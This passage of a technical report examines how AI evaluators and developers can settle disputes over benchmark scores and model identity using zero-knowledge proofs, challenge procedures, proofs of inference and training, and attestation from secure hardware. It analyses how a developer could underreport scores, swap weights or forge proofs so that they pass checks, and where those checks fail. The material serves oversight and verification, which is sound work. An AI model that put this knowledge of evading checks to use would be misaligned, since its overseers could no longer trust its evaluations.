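When only the developer can run the model, the evaluator can't rerun a disputed step. But it still has its own test items, its answer key and the messages the developer signed. It can use these to build a zero-knowledge proof of its accusation without showing the judge any test items.

A prover needs the secret that makes a statement true, which limits what the accusation can be about. Ana could convince Ben that the balls differed only because she could see their colours. The evaluator can therefore prove only what follows from its own secrets, the developer's signed messages and public facts. If the developer signs a score of 388, but its own signed answers match the committed key 412 times, the evaluator can prove the mismatch. Only the developer could prove that W would have answered "B" to item 203, because the proof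 requires W.

The rule also applies to the developer. If the evaluator announces a false score, the developer can't show that it is wrong, because it has the 500 answers but not the key.

### The general form

An accusation has three parts. The public inputs, *x*, are what the judge sees. The private inputs, *w*, are what the accuser keeps hidden. The relation *R* is a test that both parties agreed on before the run, with

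$$R(x, w) = 1$$

only if somebody broke the rule. For the misreported score, they look like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Public inputs | The commitment to the answer key, the developer's public key, the signed score of 388 |
| Private inputs | The answer key, the 500 signed answers, the random numbers that open the commitments |
| Relation | The openings and signatures are valid, and the number of matches isn't 388 |

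The parties can write *R* as an ordinary computer program and run it in a *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM). A zkVM proof is meant to show that the program ran correctly on the public inputs and gave the stated output, without revealing anything in between (OtterSec 2026).

The proof shows only that the accuser knows some *w* that passes the test. Whether passing means that someone cheated depends on how well the parties wrote the test. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues warn in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (2023) that a badly chosen statement can produce a proof that verifies but means nothing.

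### The same question asked twice

In an invented example, the agreement lets the evaluator repeat up to 50 of its items at secret positions among the 500. The items reach the shared environment encrypted, so the developer can't see which ones repeat. The model starts afresh on each item and uses *deterministic decoding*, which means it always gives the answer it scores highest, so a repeated question should get the same answer each time.

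The evaluator puts item *q* at positions 58 and 391. The two commitments to *q* look unrelated because each uses a different random number. The model answers "B" both times. The developer, which controls the software that signs the answers, wants a lower score, so it changes some letters at random. It signs "B" at position 58 and "D" at position 391.

As before, the developer signs commitments to its answers and sends the evaluator the openings in encrypted form. Call the evaluator's commitments to the items *c* and the developer's commitments to the answers *d*. The evaluator proves that it knows an item *q*, answers *a* and *a′*, and random numbers *r* and *s* such that

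$$c_{58} = H(r_{58}, q), \qquad c_{391} = H(r_{391}, q)$$

$$d_{58} = H(s_{58}, a), \qquad d_{391} = H(s_{391}, a'), \qquad a \neq a'$$

The judge sees the four commitments and checks the developer's signatures on them in the ordinary way. Merkle proofs show that $c_{58}$ and $c_{391}$ belong to the set of items fixed before the run. The judge learns that the developer gave two different answers to one question, but not what the question or the answers were.

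The chance of catching a cheater depends on how many items are repeated. If the true score is 410, a developer who hasn't seen the questions has to change about 15 answers to get below 400, since some changes hit answers that were already wrong. The developer escapes if none of the 15 falls on a repeated item. With 20 repeated items, the evaluator catches it about 72% of the time, and with 50, about 97%. Repeating 50 items would leave only 450 different questions, so the evaluation would measure the model slightly less precisely.

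The method catches only inconsistent tampering. A developer who loads a weaker model instead of W will pass, because the weaker model gives the same wrong answer twice. A developer who can read the items will also pass, because it can make its false answers consistent.

### Protecting an honest developer

A hostile evaluator could make an honest developer look guilty in several ways. One is to commit to *q* at both positions but send a different question at position 391. The honest answers would then differ, and the developer couldn't object because it never saw the questions. The shared environment therefore has to check, before the model reads each question, that it matches the commitment for its position.

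The evaluator could also keep the question the same and change its context, such as the instructions before it. The developer's signature has to cover commitments to everything that affects the answer: the weights, the full text the model reads and the decoding settings. The relation must require all of these to match at the two positions.

Both parties sign the root of the item tree before the run, and every signed answer includes that root. This stops the evaluator from choosing its commitments after seeing the answers. Otherwise, it could pick any two positions answered with different letters and commit to the same item at both.

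A developer could sign a commitment but send an opening that doesn't match it, which would leave the evaluator without the private input it needs. The evaluator should check each opening before it signs a receipt, and stop the run if one doesn't match.

An honest developer could be falsely accused because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. If a model answers "B" 90% of the time and "D" 10% of the time, two honest answers to the same question will differ in 18% of cases, so 50 such repeats would produce about nine false accusations. Each would come with a valid proof, because the signed answers really do differ. The parties could reduce this risk by deriving the random choices from the text of the item, so that a repeated item gets the same choices. Even with deterministic decoding, the rounding differences described earlier can change the answer when two options are nearly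 tied, so the parties also need reproducible arithmetic or a rule that excludes near-ties.

### Complaints in distributed key generation

Cryptographers already use accusations of this kind in *distributed key generation*, in which a group creates a private key that no single member holds. Each member picks a secret and sends every other member an encrypted share of it over a public channel, along with public values that let each recipient check its share. If Alice sends Bob a bad share, Bob has to get her excluded even though the other members can't read it.

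In an older protocol, Bob could simply complain, and Alice then had to prove her innocence. Schindler (2022), in *Advances in Distributed Randomness*, describes EthDKG, which puts the burden on Bob. Alice has a private key *a* and a public key $g^a$, and Bob has *b* and $g^b$. Both can compute the key that encrypts the share:

$$K = g^{ab}$$

Bob publishes *K*, and everyone can decrypt the share and see that it is bad. But a false *K* would turn a good share into garbage and frame Alice, which is the danger that Asharov and Orlandi pointed out. Bob therefore has to prove that *K* is correct without revealing *b*. He shows that the same power turns $g$ into $g^b$ and $g^a$ into *K*. The standard proof goes like this:

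1. Bob picks a random number *v* and computes $T_1 = g^v$ and $T_2 = (g^a)^v$.
2. He hashes $T_1$, $T_2$ and the public values to get a challenge *e*.
3. He publishes $T_1$, $T_2$ and $z = v + eb$.
4. Anyone can check that $g^z = T_1 \cdot (g^b)^e$ and $(g^a)^z = T_2 \cdot K^e$.

If *K* is false, a single *z* can satisfy both equations for at most one value of *e*, and Bob can't control the hash's output. The random *v* keeps *b* hidden.

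Schindler ran the protocol on Ropsten, a public Ethereum test network. In tests with up to 256 participants, a smart contract could verify every step. This is good evidence that accusers can meet the burden of proof at little expense, though the disputed message was only a number.

Alice and Bob use the same key *K* in both directions, so publishing it reveals everything they encrypted to each other with it. If the evaluator and developer used one key for the whole run, a single accusation would expose all 500 items, so they would need a fresh key for each message. Even then, this method reveals the disputed message in full, so it suits disputes over answers better than disputes over test items.

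In *Distributed Key Generation with Smart Contracts using zk-SNARKs*, Sober, Kobelt and colleagues (2022) have the accused answer a complaint with a zero-knowledge proof. In *NI-DKG*, Kampa, Escrich and colleagues (2026) instead make every participant supply a proof from the start, so that nobody has to complain. They argue that disputes need deadlines and give attackers more to exploit.

### Proving that software has a flaw

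A security researcher who finds a way to break into a program has a similar problem. As *Cheesecloth* (2023) explains, publishing the method at once could harm the program's users, but if the researcher tells only the vendor, the vendor can ignore the report. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the flaw exists. The program is public, the researcher's malicious input is private, and the proof shows that the input makes the program do something it shouldn't.

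Green and colleagues built such proofs for the compiled code of small programs. They used hacking exercises in which the player must open a smart lock run by a simple processor, the MSP430. Their proofs show that some input opens the lock.

| Exercise | Processor cycles | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | 2,392 | 22 seconds | 7 seconds | 295 MB |
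| Novosibirsk | 19,833 | 89 seconds | 63 seconds | 1.1 GB |
| Vladivostok | 50,823 | 454 seconds | 152 seconds | 6 GB |

Each instruction takes 10,691 AND gates to prove, so the longest run takes more than 500 million. The accusation about the repeated item is far smaller. If *q* is 1,000 bytes long, opening the four commitments takes about 36 steps of SHA-256. Green and colleagues' software proved 511 SHA-256 computations in 8 seconds on a 32-core machine, so it should prove the accusation in less than a second.

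If the evaluator also wants to hide which positions it repeated, the signatures and Merkle proofs must go inside the zero-knowledge proof, because they would reveal the positions. One earlier system took 31 seconds to prove a single signature. Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, cut this to 60 milliseconds for ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. They proved statements about a whole digital identity document in 1.2 seconds on a phone. The accusation involves two signatures and a few dozen hashes, which should be practical to prove on any laptop.

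The comparison with software flaws is imperfect because the researcher can run the vulnerable program, which is public, but the evaluator can't run W. An evaluator who finds a prompt that makes W misbehave can therefore prove only that the developer signed a bad answer to that prompt.

### A forged proof that passed

According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, its researchers found that quantum computers could break the cryptography behind cryptocurrencies with fewer resources than previously realised. In 2026 they used a zero-knowledge proof to show that their quantum circuit existed while keeping it secret. For the proof, they ran a simulator in a zkVM to test the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and count its operations.

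Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company forged a better result two weeks later. Google's circuit used 17 million operations, including at least 2.1 million Toffoli gates, which are especially resource-intensive. Google's verification software accepted a proof of a circuit with 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, though no such circuit existed. The simulator didn't check that its private input was well formed, so an invalid instruction code made it carry out a Toffoli operation without counting it. A second bug let the forged circuit do things that no quantum computer can. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand.

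The bugs were in the program, and the proof system worked as intended. Proof systems have bugs too. In June 2026 Axiom reported a flaw in the proof system stwo-cairo that let a dishonest prover get unmodified verifiers to accept forged proofs of false statements.

For an evaluation, this is the most serious objection to zero-knowledge accusations. The accuser supplies the private input, so an evaluator who knows of such a bug can frame an innocent developer. The developer can't point out what is wrong with an input it isn't allowed to see. If the accusation were a signed contradiction instead, the developer could at least read the two messages.

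Making the positions public limits the damage. If the developer signed "B" both times, it can refute the charge by opening its two answer commitments, which reveals only those two letters. But a clever forger would choose two positions where the honest answers differ, and the charge would then depend entirely on the proof that the two items are the same. The parties should keep that part of the program very small, examine it together before the run, and perhaps require proofs from two independently built systems. Checking the signatures outside the proof also leaves less code to get wrong.

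### Proofs for everyone and proofs for one judge

A recording of an interactive proof, like the video of Ana and Ben, convinces nobody else. Green and colleagues' proofs are non-interactive, so a researcher can post one on a website for anyone to check.

The choice can also change what a proof means. Some programs arrange their memory at random as a defense against attacks. Green and colleagues explain that if the verifier picks the random arrangement, a successful proof implies that the attack works on average. A prover working alone can try many arrangements in private and publish the one that worked, so the proof shows only that the attack can succeed.

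A *designated-verifier proof* is a non-interactive proof that convinces only a named judge. The evaluator proves that either the developer broke the rule or the evaluator knows the judge's private key. The judge knows that the key is safe, so the developer must have broken the rule. Anyone else cannot rule out that the judge made the proof.

| Kind of proof | Whom it convinces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
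| Non-interactive | Anyone | The accuser can't limit who uses it |
| Interactive | The verifier who chose the challenges | Every new judge needs a new session |
| Designated-verifier | The holder of the named key | Anyone who steals the key can frame the accused |

With a panel of three judges, the second half of the statement needs careful wording. If it is "or I know the private key of any one of the three judges", each judge has to wonder whether a colleague helped the evaluator. If it is "or I know all three judges' private keys", each judge can rule that out by having kept their own key safe, but the proof is less private because it also convinces any outsider who trusts at least one of the judges.

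Rivals will usually need a public proof, because the ruling has to persuade governments that don't trust the judge. A designated-verifier proof could work for a first, confidential complaint that gives the developer a chance to settle. If the judge ignores the complaint, the evaluator can make a public proof from the same secrets.

### What the accusation itself gives away

Zero knowledge hides the private inputs but not the fact that the evaluator made an accusation. If the positions are public, the developer learns that items 58 and 391 are the same. It might also learn the item's approximate length, because proving a longer item takes more hashing. Green and colleagues leave the running time of an attack public and note that the prover can disguise it by padding. An evaluator could similarly pad all its items to the same length.

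The developer can also learn from the absence of an accusation. If the evaluator always accuses at once, the developer can change one answer, wait, and conclude that the item at that position isn't repeated if no accusation follows. An accusation would reveal that the item is repeated, but the developer would also be convicted. The evaluator can prevent most of this leakage by holding all accusations until the run is over and choosing new items to repeat, at new positions, for the next run.

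The Google case shows that revealing only the existence of a secret can help others find it. Gidney (2026) reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that a researcher in France matched the hidden circuits about two months after the proofs appeared, using ideas from papers the Google team had already published. Gidney, who had found the original improvement, gives three reasons to expect such secrets to leak. Announcing a hidden solution draws attention to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and the announcement tells everyone whom to pressure for it. He enjoyed the experiment but doesn't think it is the right strategy in future, and he favours publishing openly.

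An accusation about the repeated item carries little of this risk, because knowing that a developer answered inconsistently helps nobody solve the question. The risk is greater if the evaluator proves that a model correctly answered a secret question about, say, breaking into a power grid. Every reader would then learn that a working answer exists and which company's model can produce it, so the evaluator has a good reason to address the proof to one judge.

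## Zero-knowledge answers demanded from the accused

When a party is accused of swapping weights or miscounting a score, only that party holds the secret needed to check the charge. The judge can still decide the case by requiring the party to prove, in zero knowledge, that it followed the rules.

### The challenge procedure

Suppose the evaluator suspects that a weaker model produced some or all of the 500 answers. The procedure goes like this:

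1. Before the run, the developer commits to W. Both parties sign a list of the questions that either may ask later, with a deadline for answering and a penalty for failing to answer.
2. When the run ends, both sign the root of the transcript, so neither can change it.
3. The evaluator challenges some of the answers.
4. By the deadline, the developer supplies a proof that the committed weights, given the committed item, produce the answer it signed.
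5. The judge checks the proof. If it is valid, the judge dismisses the challenge. If it is invalid or missing, the developer pays the penalty.

The evaluator can choose answers at random, or it can give a reason for choosing particular ones, such as that a released model easily solves problems the evaluated model failed. A random choice has to come after step 2. Otherwise the developer could answer the chosen items honestly and tamper with the rest. To stop either party from steering the choice, each commits to a random number before the run, and the two numbers together determine which answers are chosen.

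The number of challenges needed depends on the kind of cheating. If the weaker model and W give different letters on 100 of the 500 items, 20 random challenges expose the swap 99% of the time. If the developer altered only 15 answers, 50 challenges catch it about 80% of the time and 100 catch it about 97% of the time.

A random challenge also involves no accusation, which matters between governments. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) noted that no state had ever invoked the challenge mechanism of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A right may go unused if using it requires one state to accuse another.

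### The burden of proof

Zero-knowledge accusations put the burden of proof on the accuser. Here the developer has promised to answer, so the judge can penalise silence, as in the deposit scheme, without knowing anything about W. Tribunals have their own rules on what to infer from a refusal to answer, but the parties needn't rely on them if their agreement specifies the penalty.

If the developer doesn't produce a proof, the judge should rule only that it failed to answer, not that it swapped the weights. The developer may have lost a file or hit a software bug. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) built a system for proving that a secret program meets a public specification, and they stress that a failed attempt doesn't show that the program violates it. The penalty for not answering still has to be at least as severe as the one for swapping, or a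 guilty developer would always choose not to answer.

When the accused must answer with a proof, an innocent developer is safe only if it can always prove a true statement, a property called completeness, whereas against an accusation it is safe if nobody can prove a false one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking commercial AI services, sets a target of at most one failure in about a million honest responses. At that rate, an honest developer asked to prove all 500 answers would fail at least one proof in about one run in 2,100.

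A software bug like the one Trail of Bits exploited would let a guilty developer escape if the accused supplies the zero-knowledge proof, but could convict an innocent one if the accuser does.

### The commitment decides what the judge can ask

The judge can only demand proofs about things the accused fixed beforehand. If the developer committed to W but not to the instructions that precede each question, it could respond to a challenge by searching for instructions that make W give the signed letter. Committing to the weights alone also does not fix how the machine rounded its numbers, which can change an answer. The parties therefore have to choose the proof system before they commit, because it determines the exact version of the model they can later prove things about.

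An evaluator can also use a commitment to question the developer after the evaluation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report, proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods, and would tell an auditor whether it is the version that outsiders evaluated. Such a proof could settle the earlier dispute over a released model that seemed much stronger than its score of 388. The evaluator would ask the developer to prove that W produced the public service's replies. But the developer only has to answer if it promised to keep serving W or to declare every change.

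A developer who weakened W before committing to it could truthfully answer every challenge about the 500 answers, so those challenges would not expose it. The developer would have more trouble with the question about the public service, unless it was willing to sell the weakened model. The proofs also don't cover how W behaves on questions outside the test.

### Challenges that extract secrets

Even when a proof leaks nothing, the statement it proves can reveal a lot. Berrang and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a public specification could determine the secret system completely. Suppose the evaluator may ask whether a certain weight is greater than zero, then whether it is greater than 0.5, and so on. Sixteen yes-or-no answers would determine a 16-bit weight.

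One safeguard is to allow only questions that every honest party would answer the same way. "Did W produce the signed answer to item 203?" is safe because an honest developer always answers yes, whatever W contains. It would be unsafe to allow "How many of the first 250 answers were right?", because the developer could then ask about smaller and smaller groups and learn which of its answers matched the key.

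An otherwise safe question still leaks information if honest parties sometimes fail to answer it. Song points out that when success depends on the model's internal values, each failure reveals a little about those values, and someone who can choose the prompts can collect such failures. The size of a proof can also reveal information. *NanoZK* (2026) avoids this by producing proofs of about 3.6 kilobytes for each part of a layer, regardless of the model's width.

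Some proof systems also limit how many answers a party can safely give. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a fast system that isn't zero-knowledge and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. With one proof per item, the developer would reach that number in about 40 runs. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

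The evaluator might also make challenges just to waste the developer's time. The agreement can limit each side to a fixed number of challenges per run and make a challenger pay for proofs that turn out to be valid. If proving 20 answers takes a few minutes, a deadline of several days leaves plenty of time to fix ordinary breakdowns.

### Turning a network into equations

To prove what W answered, the developer must first express the model as a set of equations, called *constraints*. The usual method reduces the computation to additions and multiplications in a *finite field*, a set of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime *p*, as hours do on a clock (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*).

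Take a neuron with inputs 3 and 2 and weights 4 and −5. It adds the weighted inputs, then replaces any negative result with 0. The prover writes down every intermediate value:

$$4 \times 3 = 12, \qquad -5 \times 2 = -10, \qquad 12 + (-10) = 2$$

The last operation isn't an addition or a multiplication, so the prover instead shows that the pair (2, 2) is in an agreed table of inputs and outputs, which doesn't include pairs such as (2, 0).

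A large model produces too many of these values for a judge to check individually, so the prover encodes them as a polynomial, commits to it, and proves its value at a few randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the field is much larger than *d*, a random point will almost certainly expose a false value.

Random checks also reduce the work of proving matrix multiplications, which take up most of a model's computing. To check that *C* = *AB*, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

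$$A(Br) = Cr$$

For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, this takes about 200 million multiplications instead of 550 billion.

Wrapping could let a prover pass off one number as another. On a clock with 97 numbers, for example, 100 and 3 are the same. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because small numbers are faster to handle, and has to prove for each operation that no result is large enough to wrap.

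### Whole numbers against floating-point numbers

The matrix test works in a finite field because the arithmetic is exact. With floating-point numbers, rounding occurs at different stages in computing $A(Br)$ and $Cr$, so the test would reject honestly computed results, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain.

Most systems avoid this by running the proof on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. FlashProve's whole-number model chose a different next token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the lower rate applied to the 500 answers, a developer who ran the original model honestly would be unable to prove about 34 of them.

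The parties should therefore use the whole-number version in the evaluation. This can change the score slightly. On a standard multiple-choice test, Solberg's versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the originals, equivalent to 8 questions out of 500. A difference of that size could move a model across the threshold of 400, which is a reason to require the developer to release the same version.

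Proving each floating-point operation exactly would take much more computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiplication needs about 90 constraints and that 1,024 GPUs can process a billion constraints a second. At that rate, proving one token from the large model considered earlier, which uses $10^{12}$ multiplications per token, would take about 25 hours.

Song instead lets the model run in its usual floating-point form and proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation are within rounding tolerances. This suits customers who worry that a provider is saving money by running a cheaper model. Under the default settings, however, a provider could skip almost half the computing in each category, or replace almost half the tokens of a response, and still pass. A developer who wants a lower score could do nearly all the work honestly and corrupt one small step that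 decides the answer letter, and spot checks would probably miss it. Song explicitly excludes such small tampering from its design goals.

### How long proofs of model runs take

These proofs have become much faster in two years. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the largest model proved with ezkl, a general-purpose tool used for evaluation results in 2024, had 250,000 parameters (weights). In the same year zkLLM, a system designed for language models, proved a model with 13 billion, taking 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens. Anchuri and colleagues found that zkLLM took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters and produced a 183-kilobyte proof that took 2.36 seconds to check.

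Solberg reports these measurements for the two leading systems of November 2026, each running on a single GPU:

| System | Parameters | Text | Time to prove | Main memory | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 108 GB | 141 MB | No |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | 188 GB | 362 MB | No |
| Sable | 30.5 billion, 3.3 billion used per token | 4,096 tokens | 85 seconds | 77 GB | 111 MB | No |
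| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, 16.2 billion used per token | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds for all 24 | 260 GB | 19 MB per prompt | Yes |

Proving is still much slower than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that it takes 70 to 95 times as long, and Solberg reports 41 to 50 times as long for the 32.5-billion-parameter model.

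Proving time is no longer the main obstacle for short answers. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token after the prompt, which is a serious limitation for a chatbot but enough for an evaluation with one-letter answers. At the measured speed, a developer could prove all 500 answers of a model like the one in the table in about 78 minutes on one GPU, after a one-time commitment that takes 39 minutes. If W used ten times as many parameters per token and proving time grew in proportion, the proofs would take about 13 hours.

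Anchuri and colleagues' method is even faster. It commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and answers a challenge by opening a sample of the values. But each answer, about 3.4 megabytes, includes real weights, so a developer hiding W from a rival could hardly use it.

### A proof that needs both secrets

The larger obstacle is that proving what W answered to item 203 requires both W and the item, and no single party has both. The parties have two ways around this.

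The evaluator could give the developer the challenged items after the run so that the developer can make the proofs. The judge would still see only commitments, but the developer would learn those items, so the evaluator couldn't use them again. Replacing 20 items per run may be acceptable, but catching subtle tampering takes 100, which would be a heavy burden to replace.

The other way is to make the proofs inside the shared environment, which already holds both secrets. The developer then learns none of the items, and the evaluator can ask for all 500 proofs. This is stronger than the secure environment alone, because a developer who broke into the machine might steal the items but still couldn't produce a valid proof of a false answer. Each proof would also have to show that the prompt matches the evaluator's commitment, which adds only a few hash computations per item.

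### Proving how a model was trained

Some accusations concern how the developer made W. The evaluator might allege that the developer trained it on leaked test items or used more computing power than a treaty allows. Proving a training run is far harder than proving an answer, because the run has an enormous number of steps, each of which changes the weights.

Measured results cover only small parts of the task. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the operations it covers took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. For the largest model, this commitment takes about half an hour, which is far too slow to repeat after every training step.

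Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a random sample of the training steps. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, the training data and the starting weights. It proves one full step on data the auditor picks, to show that its machines run the committed procedure. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six arrays per layer at every step and publish them in a chain. The auditor signs the end of the chain before anyone opens the random seed that selects the steps to check. The developer then reruns those steps from stored weights and proves in a zkVM that sampled values agree with the published roots.

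Commitments alone wouldn't be enough, since the developer could publish consistent roots for a training run that never took place. The proposal therefore includes network taps, which record fingerprints of the traffic between the machines, and the proofs must also agree with that traffic. The developer could also commit to a limit on total computing, and each proof would update a running total and show that the total was still below the limit.

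Sampling can miss small violations. For each matrix multiplication it checks, the auditor picks 4,605 entries, which is practically certain to catch a change affecting 1% of all entries but would almost always miss a change to a single entry. The auditor can also miss violations by checking too few steps. If the developer broke the rules in 1% of steps, the auditor would have to check about 300 random steps for a 95% chance of finding one of them.

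The headline figure is an overhead of 2–10% for training a 405-billion-parameter model. Only part of it comes from measurement:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic reproducible slows training by 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Computing the Merkle roots adds 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised software |
| Proving one full training step takes 1,024 GPUs about 7 hours | Calculated from estimated constraints and speed |
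| A deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months | Forecast |

The 2–10% figure also excludes a common way of splitting a model across the GPUs within one machine. Existing software can make that method reproducible only by reducing the bandwidth between them by 64–89%.

The proposal lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to change each weight, in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has done this for a full language model, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, both of which are important in current systems. A run of 10 million GPU-hours may also contain 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, and an honest developer couldn't prove a sampled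 value that one of these errors had changed. The 36-month forecast seems optimistic because it depends on progress on all these problems.

### Proving that the grading was correct

A charge of wrong grading is much easier to answer. Suppose the developer expected about 412 and the evaluator announces 388. With the same private inputs that it would use to accuse the developer of misreporting a score, the evaluator proves that

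$$\#\{\,i : \text{answer}_i = \text{key}_i\,\} = 388$$

where the answers and the key are the committed ones. The judge and the developer learn only that the score is correct.

The proof has to open 500 commitments to the key and 500 to the answers, which takes about 1,000 hash computations, and then run the small grading circuit. At the speed Green and colleagues measured for SHA-256, the proof would take about 16 seconds on a 32-core machine. That is fast enough for the evaluator to attach a proof to every score, so the developer would never need to challenge one.

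The proof doesn't show that the answer key is right. It also works only when a fixed program does the grading. In the Gemini pilot, people graded the answers, and nobody can turn their judgement into constraints. If an AI model does the grading, as often happens with long written answers, the evaluator must also prove that the model was run correctly. That proof would need a zero-knowledge system even if the grading model's weights were public, because the values inside the run depend on the secret test items and answer key.

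## Attestation reports from secure hardware as evidence

Proving in zero knowledge what a model answered takes many times as long as running the model. Secure hardware can provide evidence of the answer almost immediately in an *attestation report*, a statement about which program a processor is running, signed with a key inside that processor. A judge who accepts the report is trusting the processor and its manufacturer rather than a mathematical proof.

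An attestation report could catch a developer who runs a weaker model and hands over the genuine W afterwards, or who signs "C" when W would have answered "B". The machine itself computes the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded, and the processor signs that fingerprint together with the score. This works provided that nobody has tampered with the machine.

### From the processor's key to the manufacturer

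Intel's version of this technology, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software on a larger one. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe how its signatures lead back to Intel:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its program and settings and puts the results in an internal report.
2. A small Intel program on the same machine, the quoting enclave, checks that the internal report came from that machine and signs it with an attestation key.
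3. A second Intel program vouches for the attestation key with another signature, using a key that it derives from secrets in the processor.
4. Intel issues a certificate that ties the second program's key to that particular machine.

The judge checks these signatures in reverse order, starting from Intel's public key, and needs nothing secret from either party.

Large AI models usually run on GPUs, which sign their own reports. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's report inside the Intel report. One signature then covers both, but the combined report is only as trustworthy as the Intel key that signs it.

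### Tying the score to the weights and tests

An Intel report has a 64-byte field that the running program can fill as it likes. That is too short for a list of commitments but long enough for a hash of one. In the 500-item run, the program could fill it with

$$d = H(\text{run},\ \text{nonce},\ c_W,\ c_{\text{items}},\ c_{\text{key}},\ \text{root},\ n,\ \text{score})$$

where the three *c*'s are the commitments to the weights, items and answer key, *root* is the root of the transcript and *n* is the number of queries. The *nonce* is a random number that the parties supply just before the run, so that nobody can present an old report as a new one. The judge receives the list, recomputes *d* and compares it with the signed field.

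| What the judge compares | Accusation it can settle |
|---|---|
| $c_W$ with the developer's published commitment | Swapped weights |
| $c_{\text{items}}$ and $c_{\text{key}}$ with the evaluator's published commitments | Altered test items |
| The signed score with the announced one | Misreported score |
| *n* with the agreed limit of 500 | Queries outside the agreed scope |

These comparisons are useful as evidence only if the judge knows what the program does. The report identifies the program by its hash, so the parties have to publish the source code and a way of compiling it that always produces the same file. Anyone can then confirm that the hash belongs to a program that checks each secret file against its commitment, runs the model once per item and counts the matches. If a bug in that program makes the score wrong, the processor will still sign it.

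### Attestable Audits

The *Attestable Audits* design by Schnabl and colleagues has three steps. First, the developer can optionally load its model into an enclave, which compresses it and issues a report linking the fingerprints of the original and compressed versions. Next, the developer and the evaluator load the model and the tests into a fresh enclave, which runs the tests and publishes the result in a public log. Finally, customers use the model through an enclave that signs each answer with the model's fingerprint and audit result. A customer who gets a dangerous answer from a model that passed can take that signed record to a regulator.

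The paper's text describes the audit report as covering the result, but the pseudocode signs only the fingerprints of the model and the tests and publishes the result separately. A system built exactly from the pseudocode would let a developer attach a false score to a genuine report.

The prototype ran a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues compared it with an ordinary machine using the same number of processor cores and with a GPU running the uncompressed model.

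| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, actually compares the GPU with the ordinary machine. At the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The enclave's protection slowed the model by only about 10%. The rest of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU and from renting a larger machine to host the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times on GPUs that support secure computing.

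Accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower in the enclave than on the GPU, or 37 to 38 items out of 500. The paper attributes the gap to compression and a lower limit on how much text the model could read. As with the whole-number models, the developer should have to release the version that was evaluated.

### What the judge takes on trust

Even after checking every signature, the judge has to trust that the manufacturer built the processor properly and certifies only genuine ones. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) lists several trusted components besides the processor, including the software module that isolates virtual machines and the program that loads it. Nvidia's system is harder to assess. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports a lack of transparency and scarce specifications, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later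 security study, found that proprietary components hindered analysis.

Trust in the manufacturer is a particular problem between governments, because Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon are all American companies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer who works with these systems, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for the processors they ship, and that a government could secretly order them to hand them over. The review calls this speculative, but a rival government accused of cheating based on an American processor's signature would surely raise it.

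A report also doesn't show where the machine is. The review notes that Google publishes the startup software for its protected virtual machines, so anyone can run it on a machine at home and get a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre. The location matters because the processor isn't secure against attacks by its owner.

### Forged reports for under $1,000

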